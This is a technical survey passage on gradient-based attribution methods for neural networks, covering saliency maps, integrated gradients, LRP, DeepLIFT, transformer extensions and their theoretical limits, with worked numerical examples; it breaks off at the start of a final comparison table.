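A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes with each input, while an attribution measures how much each input contributes to the output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a linear model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds $10 to the prediction if it goes into the second investment and $1.05 if it goes into the first. If the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, however, the first contributes $105,000 to the prediction and the second only $10,000.

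In a linear model, multiplying each input by its gradient gives that input's exact contribution to the output. A neural network's gradient changes as the inputs change, so the same multiplication can give badly wrong contributions.

### Saliency maps and gradient times input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treated a network as approximately linear near the photograph they wanted to explain. The gradient then plays the part of the linear model's weights, and its size at a pixel shows how strongly a slight change there would affect the class score S. A colour pixel has three rates, one per colour channel, and the saliency map uses the largest absolute value:

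M(pixel) = max over the three channels of |∂S/∂x|

S is normally the logit, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

Taking the absolute value discards the gradient's sign. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports that this makes maps of photographs clearer, possibly because the sign depends on context. For example, brightening a ball makes it stand out more on a dark background but less on a white one. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the values at the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

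To get from rates to contributions, the next method multiplies each rate by its input:

R_i = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. In the excess network at (0.3, 0.4), the product gives scores of 0.3 and 0.4, the same as occlusion.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives any pixel coded as 0 a score of zero. If black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Multiplying also makes the maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from edges in the photograph itself.

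### Averaging over noisy copies

Saliency maps often contain bright pixels that seem randomly scattered. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph by amounts too small to see and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient changed sharply, partly because the slope of a ReLU unit jumps when the unit switches on or off. In the excess network, for example, the gradient is (1, 1) at (0.5, 0.48) and (0, 0) at (0.5, 0.52).

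SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) · sum over the copies of [∂S/∂x_i at x + noise]

The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.1 and many copies, the average rate is about 0.56 at the first of those two points and 0.44 at the second, so the jump almost disappears. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

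Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, on a random sample of 200 images. A clearer map is not necessarily more faithful. They acknowledge that the network may really depend on scattered pixels, and that the noise may sharpen the maps for some other reason, such as affecting some textures more than others.

### Saturation at (1, 1)

At (1, 1), the excess network's output is flat at 1, so both the gradient and the gradient times the input are (0, 0). SmoothGrad hardly helps, because even with σ = 0.2, only about one noisy copy in 5,000 would have a sum below 1, where the gradient is not zero.

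Researchers call this saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses almost the same network at the same point to show that perturbation methods such as occlusion can fail there too.

| Method at (1, 1) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
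| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A simple model-agnostic method fails on this input, as do the two simplest gradient methods, so the failure is not due to gradients alone. The methods that succeed account for what happens when both inputs are low.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The baseline stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. Each feature's average rate is then multiplied by the distance between its baseline value and its actual value:

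IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of [∂F/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here F is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the excess network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), where the inputs sum to 2α. The gradient is (1, 1) until α reaches 0.5 and (0, 0) after that. The gradient averages 0.5 for each input, and each input changes by 1, so both score 0.5.

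The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The proof is short.

1. Let g(α) be the output at the point a fraction α of the way along the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x).
2. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all features of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i at that point.
3. Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the right side becomes the sum of the IG scores.

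The proof still holds for ReLU, despite its corners, as long as the line crosses them only at isolated points, because single points add nothing to an integral.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over m points. With five evenly spaced points, from α = 0.2 to α = 1, the gradient is (1, 1) at only the first two. Each input then scores 0.4, and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, each input scores 0.48, for a total of 0.96. Completeness therefore lets users check the approximation, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding points if the total is too far off. They usually needed 20 to 300 points to get within 5%, but up to 1,000 for a translation network.

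The method helped Sundararajan and colleagues find faults in other networks. One network sorted questions by the type of answer they need, and the scores showed that it used the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which didn't distinguish between atoms of the same type if they had the same kinds of bonds.

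Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but any path that moves every feature from its baseline value to its actual value without reversing direction gives scores that sum to the same total. Shapley values from a single baseline are an average over paths that change one feature at a time, with one path for each order of the features. The two methods can disagree. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), x1 is the smaller value all the way along the straight line, so integrated gradients gives (1, 0). Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), because the output rises only at the second change, and each feature changes second in one of the two orders.

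Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. Averages over several paths can also do this, and for min, Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other. Some later variants adapt the path to the network, and others start from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpen it. GradientSHAP averages over random baselines and random points along the path.

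### Discarding negative signals

Integrated gradients requires many backward passes. Other methods use only one, but change how the signal passes back through ReLU units.

| Method | When the signal passes back through a ReLU unit |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The unit received a positive number in the forward pass |
| Deconvolution | The signal is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | Both of these are true |

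Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution to show which patterns in an image excite a feature map. Simonyan and colleagues later showed that deconvolution is equivalent to computing a gradient, except in how it handles ReLU. Guided backpropagation often produces the sharpest maps, but both it and deconvolution discard negative signals, so they can miss features that lower the output.

Both methods can also miss features that raise the output. In the shortfall network, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x1 + x2)), the signal reaching the second hidden unit is −1. Both methods discard it, so x1 and x2 score zero whatever their values. The excess network sends a signal of 1 to its first hidden unit and −1 to its second. Both methods keep the 1, so each input scores 1, even at (1, 1), where the true gradient is zero. The two networks compute the same function, yet the inputs look important in one and irrelevant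 in the other.

### Sharing out relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output's value, which it calls relevance, and divides this among the units in the layer below. Each unit's share depends on how much it contributed to the sums in the forward pass. In the version known as ε-LRP, the rule is

R_i = sum over j of [x_i · w_ij / (z_j + ε)] · R_j

where x_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij is its weight to unit j, and z_j is the whole sum that unit j received, including its added constant. The small number ε has the same sign as z_j and prevents division by zero. Relevance passes through ReLU unchanged.

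At (1, 1), the hidden units of the excess network have values 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. The first unit therefore gets a relevance of 2 and the second −1. The first unit's sum was 1 + 1, so it passes 1 to each input. The second unit's sum was 1 + 1 − 1, so it passes −1 to each input and +1 to the constant. Each input ends up with a relevance of 0, and all the relevance goes to the constant.

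This is the same result as gradient times input, and Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that the two methods always agree on networks of this kind. LRP starts from a different idea, but it does not solve saturation in a ReLU network when it includes the constants.

DeepLIFT, the method in their 2017 paper, solves it by comparing each unit with its value in a separate run on the baseline. At each non-linear function, it replaces the slope with a ratio:

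multiplier = (change in the function's output from the baseline run) / (change in its input)

Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the input to the excess network's second hidden unit rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2, although its slope at (1, 1) is 1. The first unit's multiplier is 1. Since the network subtracts the second unit's output from the first's, each network input gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This matches the integrated gradients result but takes only one backward pass.

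The ratio also avoids the sudden jumps that a threshold can cause. A unit that computes ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0.01 when x = 10.01. Gradient times input then gives x a score of 10.01 and the constant a score of −10, but just below x = 10 it gives x a score of zero. DeepLIFT, with a baseline of 0, gives x a score of 0.01 at x = 10.01.

This version of DeepLIFT, called the Rescale rule, gives (1, 0) for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), as integrated gradients does. Another version, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately. At each non-linear function, it averages the effect of adding the positive changes before the negative ones and after them, then does the same for the negative changes. This applies the idea behind Shapley values inside a single unit, and for min it gives (0.5, 0.5). Shrikumar and colleagues still prefer Rescale in some layers, because RevealCancel can assign scores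 to noise that never gets past a unit's threshold.

### One formula with a replaceable part

Ancona and colleagues showed that three of these methods are the same calculation with one part changed. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the signal by the slope f′(z) at each non-linear function f, where z is the function's input. Each method uses its own factor at that step, then multiplies the final result by the network's input or by that input's difference from the baseline.

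| Method | Factor at each non-linear function | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | x |
| ε-LRP | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | [f(z) − f(z′)] / (z − z′) | x − x′ |

Here x′ is the baseline and z′ is the value of z in the baseline run. A programmer can therefore implement ε-LRP or DeepLIFT by overriding the gradient of the non-linear functions and leaving the rest of backpropagation unchanged.

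Integrated gradients and occlusion also fit the pattern, using averages of the true gradient. Integrated gradients averages it as all features move together from the baseline to the input. Occlusion is equivalent to averaging it as one feature moves from zero to its actual value while the others stay fixed. At (1, 1), this raises the sum of the features from 1 to 2, where the excess network's output is flat, so the average gradient is zero.

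Ancona and colleagues give conditions under which the methods coincide.

- If the model is linear, all five methods agree, provided the baseline is zero.
- If every non-linear function is ReLU, ε-LRP equals gradient times input, because ReLU(z)/z is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, exactly like the slope.
- If the network has no added constants and f(0) = 0, ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline.

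In a ReLU network without constants, then, the three methods in the table agree, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline agrees with them. Scaling down such a network's input scales down the sum that every unit receives by the same factor, so no unit switches on or off between the baseline and the input, and the gradient stays the same. The disagreements in the excess network come from a single constant, the −1 in its second unit.

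The framework also shows where some methods fail. ε-LRP uses the ratio f(z)/z in place of the activation function's slope. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is 0.5 at z = 0, so at z = 0.01 this ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave meaningless maps for networks with sigmoid units.

Ancona and colleagues' formula for DeepLIFT can produce scores that add up to the wrong total when a network multiplies values. For ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2) at (2, 1), the output is 1, but the formula gives each input a score of 1, so the total is 2. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT avoids this with a rule for products that splits the joint part of the change equally between the two factors.

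### Three axioms

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so Sundararajan and colleagues argued for judging methods by properties that any good attribution should have. They treated sensitivity and implementation invariance as fundamental, and completeness as a stronger form of sensitivity.

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature's score is not zero.
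- **Completeness:** the scores sum to the output minus the baseline's output.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.

The table gives each method's general guarantees. The entry for ε-LRP assumes a ReLU network whose constants receive a share of the relevance.

| Method | Sensitivity | Completeness | Implementation invariance |
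|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad | No | No | Yes |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | No | No | No |
| ε-LRP | No | No | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Yes, without products | Yes, without products | No |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shapley values, single baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Occlusion satisfies sensitivity even though it fails at (1, 1), because the axiom covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in a single feature. At (2, 0), for example, removing x1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x1 scores 1, while the gradient is still (0, 0). Only completeness rules out scores of (0, 0) at (1, 1).

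DeepLIFT's failure is easiest to see in a pair of networks from Sundararajan and colleagues' appendix:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input, including 1 at (3, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Both attributions sum to 1, so completeness does not help to choose between them.

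Whether LRP gives f and g the same scores depends on how it treats the constants. If the constants receive a share of the relevance, LRP gives (3, −1) for both networks. If only the units share the relevance, it gives the same two conflicting sets of scores as DeepLIFT. This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same pair to argue that LRP violates implementation invariance, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the claim, but LRP must give f and g the same scores if it equals gradient times input on ReLU networks.

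Even a method that satisfies all three axioms cannot describe every effect of removing features. At (1, 1), removing x1 or x2 alone changes the output by 0, and removing both changes it by 1. No pair of scores can match all three changes, since two zeros do not add up to 1. Occlusion's scores of (0, 0) match the single removals, while integrated gradients' scores of (0.5, 0.5) match only the removal of both. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they studied can match the effect of every possible removal only if the model behaves linearly.

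### Why transformers needed new rules

Much of a transformer's computation multiplies and divides numbers that all depend on the input. In an attention layer, the network gives each token a score for every token it can draw on, and softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. The layer then uses the weights to average vectors called values, one per token. Normalisation layers divide each token's activations by a measure of their overall size.

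Normalisation breaks gradient times input. Suppose a layer divides the activations (3, 4) by their length, 5, so the first output is 3/5 = 0.6. The gradient of this output is (0.128, −0.096), and multiplying it by the activations gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. The scores cancel for any activations because scaling both activations by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged.

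*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers were unreliable. It extended LRP to treat the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as fixed numbers during the backward pass. With the divisor fixed at 5, the first activation gets 0.6 and the second gets 0, which add up to the output. Fixing the attention weights makes attention linear too, but it leaves out how the input determined which tokens received attention.

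*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) sends relevance through the attention weights as well, using a rule for each type of operation.

1. **Weighted sums** use the ε-LRP rule.
2. **Non-linear functions** applied to one number at a time pass relevance back unchanged.
3. **Normalisation** also passes relevance back unchanged.
4. **Sums of products**, such as attention weights times values, first divide the relevance among the products in proportion to their size. Each product then gives half of its share to each of its two factors.
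5. **Softmax** uses R_i = x_i · (r_i − s_i · r), where x_i is a score, s_i is the resulting weight, r_i is that weight's relevance and r is the total relevance of all the weights.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the softmax rule is gradient times input applied to softmax alone. The rule has a second term because raising one score lowers all the other weights.

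Suppose a token gives two others attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and both have a value of 2. The output is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. If the output's relevance is also 2, the two products get 1.5 and 0.5. Half of each, 0.75 and 0.25, goes to the weights, and the other half goes to the values. The softmax rule then gives the first score x_1 · (0.75 − 0.75 · 1) = 0, and the second score also gets 0. This makes sense because the division of attention doesn't affect the output when both values are the same. But the weights' relevance of 1, half of the total, is lost.

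Descriptions of LRP as preserving relevance may therefore be inaccurate. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which uses AttnLRP's rules, states that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but the softmax rule does not guarantee this.

AttnLRP still fits Ancona and colleagues' general approach. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements a closely related method by multiplying the input by a gradient, which is computed with modified backward rules for non-linear functions, attention and normalisation. The method therefore needs about as much computation as a single backward pass, which matters for large language models.

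### Disputes over the rules for attention

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP scores with the effect of removing one part of the input at a time. It identifies AttnLRP's rules for products and softmax as sources of error, using the simpler approach with fixed attention weights for comparison. The relevance assigned by the product rule depends on the order of multiplication. If a network computes a · b · c by first multiplying a and b, the rule gives half of the relevance to c and a quarter each to a and b. If it multiplies b and c first, a gets half, and b and c get a quarter each. Both orders compute the same function, so the rule violates implementation invariance.

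Occlusion is an imperfect standard for such comparisons because it fails at (1, 1). If LRP's scores differ from occlusion's, LRP does not predict the effect of removing a single input, but this does not show that every LRP score is wrong.

Attention alone does not register the order of tokens, so transformers add information about position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored this information. They lost the relevance that belonged to a token's position, which broke conservation and hid the effect of word order.

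Hand-written rules are also difficult to carry over to new architectures. Nishankar and colleagues could apply AttnLRP to only one of the seven vision transformers in their benchmark, while plain gradients worked on all of them. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses this problem by attaching rules to basic operations instead of whole layers. Its method, DynamicLRP, works backward through the record of operations that software already keeps for backpropagation. The paper uses "model-agnostic" to mean that the method works on many network architectures. DynamicLRP needs access to a network's internal operations, so it could not explain a model that someone can only query.

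In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) avoid most of the rules by applying integrated gradients separately to each part of a transformer layer. Because of completeness, the scores for each part add up to the change in a single number that summarises that part's output. They combined the scores for the attention part with those for the rest of the layer and compared the result with integrated gradients applied to the whole layer at once. On the language model BERT, the agreement depended mainly on the baseline for attention. Using the embedding of the token whose new representation they were explaining gave some of the closest agreement.

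## Why can a correct gradient be a poor explanation?

Backpropagation computes gradients exactly, apart from rounding and the corners in ReLU. A gradient that misleads someone is therefore usually correct, but it measures something other than what they wanted to know. Some of these mismatches also affect methods that never compute a gradient, so they are not always a reason to prefer a model-agnostic method.

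### Tiny changes and large ones

In the excess network at (0.3, 0.4), the gradient is (1, 1). Raising x1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, matching the gradient. At that rate, raising x1 by 1 would raise the output by 1, but the output cannot go above 1, so it rises by only 0.3. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while people usually ask about large ones. A loan applicant wants to know what another $10,000 of income would do, and a doctor may ask whether a classifier would give the same diagnosis without the hospital's label in the corner of the scan. Gradient methods do not directly measure the effect of such changes, as Nielsen and colleagues note.

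A gradient can also greatly understate the effect of a large change. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of log(1 + e^z), a smooth relative of ReLU. At z = −5 its slope is 0.0067, which predicts that raising z by 10 will add about 0.07, but the increase is 5.

Their method for language models, HETA, adds second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient itself changes. The full table of these, the Hessian, would have almost 17 trillion entries for a 1,000-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per token, so HETA instead estimates the product of the Hessian with random vectors. It combines the result with the change in the model's prediction when a token is masked, then multiplies the total by a measure of how much information attention carries from that token to the predicted one.

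Second derivatives are still local. In the example above, including them raises the predicted change from 0.07 to 0.40, but the true change is 5. In a ReLU network, second derivatives are zero except at the corners, so they add nothing. HETA's masking step is an ordinary perturbation and can detect large effects that both kinds of derivative miss. HETA also needs more time and memory than simpler methods. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, Pramanik and colleagues computed second derivatives in only the last six layers.

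Some questions are about small changes, such as whether slight sensor noise could alter a prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats the plain gradient as reliable for such questions, provided the change is small enough. The limit depends on the model and the input. In the excess network at (0.5, 0.48), the gradient is wrong for any increase above 0.02.

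### Gradients that change from one input to the next

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the gradients of ReLU networks with random weights at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. The networks had one input, one output and 200 units in each hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually between neighbouring inputs, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

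A gradient is a sum over all the routes from input to output, and a route contributes only if every unit on it is active. Suppose each input activates half the units in a layer, and any two inputs share half of their active units. With one layer, half the routes that contribute to one input's gradient also contribute to the other's. With two layers the share is a quarter, and with L layers it is 1/2^L. The correlation between the two gradients shrinks at the same rate, so with ten layers it is about 0.001.

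Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the correlation fall much more slowly. With batch normalisation and suitable rescaling, it falls roughly as 1/√L, and Balduzzi and colleagues predict a value of 0.7 for a network of 100 layers. Transformers and many modern image classifiers have skip connections.

The theory describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. They were concerned that shattered gradients make training difficult. Although depth can make gradients erratic, the result does not show that the saliency maps of trained networks are noise.

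Gradients can also vary sharply when the outputs hardly change. In an appendix to *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add a fine ripple to a function. A ripple of 0.001 · sin(10,000x) changes the output by at most 0.001, but it changes the gradient by up to 10. The ripple would hardly affect occlusion, because it changes the difference between two outputs by at most 0.002. It would also hardly affect integrated gradients if the points on the path are close enough together to follow the ripple.

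### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret's main argument concerns the choice of output. Take a classifier with logits f_i(x) and add the same function g(x) to all of them:

exp(f_i + g) / Σ_j exp(f_j + g) = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

gradient of (f_i + g) = gradient of f_i + gradient of g

The first line shows that every probability stays the same, because the factor e^g cancels. The second shows that every logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. For example, a classifier might give a photograph a logit of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", which makes the probabilities 88% and 12%. If we add 100 times the brightness of the top left pixel to both logits, each photograph's probabilities stay the same, but that pixel now dominates the saliency map for both classes.

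Occlusion has the same problem if it measures logits, because covering the corner pixel changes both logits. The problem comes from explaining a single logit, whichever method one uses. This also qualifies the earlier claim that gradients satisfy implementation invariance. Two networks with the same probabilities can have different logits, so they count as the same function only if one is explaining the probabilities.

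An obvious solution is to take the gradient of the probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive it as

gradient of p_c = p_c × (gradient of f_c − average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities)

Adding g changes both terms in the bracket equally, so it cancels. But the probability's gradient almost vanishes when the network is confident. With two classes, it equals the difference between the two logit gradients multiplied by p(1 − p), a factor of about 0.1 at a probability of 88% and 0.0001 at 99.99%. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend probabilities for path methods such as integrated gradients, and logits for methods such as Grad-CAM that use the gradient at a single input. Explaining the cat logit minus the dog logit also removes g, without introducing the shrinking factor.

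In practice, nobody adds g on purpose, and explaining logits often works well. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that both gradient and path methods located the relevant region better when applied to logits than to probabilities.

Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet real ones often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a class's logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of that class, so its gradient points towards more typical images. They tested this on small photographs by adding terms to the training that made the measure better or worse. Improving the measure produced clearer gradients that were also better at identifying pixels the network could do without, while worsening it produced noisier gradients. Accuracy does not explain the difference, since the network with the noisiest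 gradients classified 74.9% of images correctly and the one trained for a better measure 72.2%. But penalising large gradients worked about as well, so smoothness may be the real cause. If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a saliency map for "cat" partly shows what the network treats as typical of cats, which is different from why it classified the image as "cat" rather than "dog".

### The starting point of integrated gradients

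Integrated gradients handles saturation by averaging gradients over a path, but its scores then depend on where the path starts, which is called the baseline. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, compare these scores to speed, which has no meaning without a reference point. They also point out that gradient times input is integrated gradients with a single step and a baseline of zero. Anyone who uses it has therefore chosen a baseline, perhaps without realising it.

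What zero means in an input is often only a convention. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits that give the same outputs, although one takes pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Integrated gradients gives them different maps with an all-zero baseline, but the same map if the baseline is a black image in each coding. The plain gradient is the same for both networks. The effect of the baseline can be large. If we subtract 1 from both inputs of the excess network and adjust the network so that its outputs stay the same, the input (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), which is identical to the zero baseline, and both scores drop from 0.5 to 0.

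Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero. Cui and Fan object that these two requirements can conflict. For example, the object detector DETR still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image. They propose choosing the baseline based on the input alone, then explaining how the model's output differs from its output for the baseline. A developer could use one photograph as the baseline for another.

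This describes accurately what integrated gradients computes, but it leaves the choice of baseline to the user. Cui and Fan use a black image by default, partly because they regard zero as the natural reference for pixel values, but the recoded digits contradict this. They also judge attributions by how closely the scores add up to the difference in outputs. That checks the numerical integration but not whether the scores go to the right features, since an attribution that gave the whole difference to one arbitrary pixel would also pass.

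The path used by integrated gradients can also make its scores misleading. A point halfway between a word's embedding and an all-zero vector usually corresponds to no word, yet the gradient there counts as much as one near the real input. Pramanik and colleagues add that integrated gradients can understate influence where the output changes sharply. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 between 52% and 53% of the way along the path and is otherwise flat. If the gradient is sampled at 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%, all twenty points miss the jump and every score is zero. The completeness check detects this error, but not the use of unrealistic inputs.

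### When the backward pass forgets the class

Guided backpropagation and some forms of LRP produce clean maps by changing the signal as it travels back through the network. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that, in a network with random weights and a single convolutional hidden layer with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class is being explained. The true gradient in the same network is random noise, which is appropriate because the network has learned nothing.

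Suppose the input (1, 0) activates four hidden units with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), which feed the "cat" logit with weights 1, 1, −1 and −1. The true gradient is (0, 0) because the contributions cancel. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals and adds (1, 1) to (1, −1), which gives (2, 0), the direction of the input. A "dog" logit with the opposite weights gives the same result. With many random filters, the active ones all have a positive component in the input's direction, so when they are added with positive weights, the components in other directions cancel and only the input's direction remains.

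Nie and colleagues also tested a trained classifier, VGG-16, on a photograph of a tabby cat. Saliency maps changed greatly from class to class, while guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

Versions of LRP that pass back only positive contributions lose information about the class being explained for another reason, which *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains. Each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices generally turns every starting signal towards the same direction. For example, if each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the one directly below it and 40% to the other, then after many layers the relevance is split almost evenly between the two units, whichever unit it started from.

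| Layers passed | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers the two explanations are nearly identical. The last layers, which distinguish the classes, have the least influence on the map because their signal passes through the most multiplications. The effect is slower in convolutional networks because small filters keep distant parts of the image separate for several layers.

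True gradients avoid this problem because their matrices contain negative numbers, and ε-LRP avoids it too. AttnLRP uses the ε-LRP rule for weighted sums, so the proof does not cover it. DeepLIFT also avoids the problem, because it lets positive and negative contributions mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT's explanations also stopped depending on the class.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, defend these methods by arguing that the maps show which information from the input the network uses, and that people are wrong to read them as scores. They also extend Nie and colleagues' theorem to a wider family of methods, including positive-only LRP. But by their extended theorem, the information shown for a random network is roughly the entire image. Even on their reading, a map that looks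 much the same for "cat" and "dog" cannot explain why the network chose one of them.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues' main result concerns methods that satisfy completeness and are linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions that each use a different feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

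Suppose someone wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within some distance of its current value. The theorem further requires the baseline, or at least some of the baselines if there are several, to lie outside that range. It also requires a family of possible models that can combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

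By the theorem, no rule for deciding whether the output responds to the feature can then do better than guessing if it uses only the attribution scores. If a rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model that responds in a given way, it is wrong at least 80% of the time for some model that does not respond.

Three models of a single feature show why. The baseline is 0 and the current value is 1.

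| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising the feature slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 1 at 0.8, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| Rises to 1.2 at 0.8, then falls steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

The score is 1 in all three cases because completeness makes it depend only on the two outputs. Adding features that the models ignore doesn't change this score, since linearity and completeness give those features scores of zero. SHAP usually averages over many baselines, but one can still change the model outside the range until the average gives the desired score. The proof generalises this construction to any two local behaviours.

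The theorem shows that completeness and linearity provide no guarantee about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey overstate this when they summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, since integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both properties.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image test was hard because it treated each pixel as a separate feature.

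Integrated gradients still explains the difference in output between the input and the baseline, as completeness requires. But it can be wrong about the effect of small changes to the input, whereas the plain gradient can be wrong about large ones.

The theorem also allows testing directly whether a model responds to a feature: one can change the feature by random amounts and look at the output. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs, five runs are enough, by Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, for a better than 90% chance of detecting a 1% response to changes of up to 5% in one feature. For ten pixels that may act together, such as part of a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 runs. Getting this guarantee may therefore mean giving up the speed that made gradients attractive.

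### Which limits belong to gradients?

Some of these limits arise only with gradients or changed backward passes, but others also affect model-agnostic methods.

| Limit | Gradient-based methods affected | Model-agnostic methods affected |
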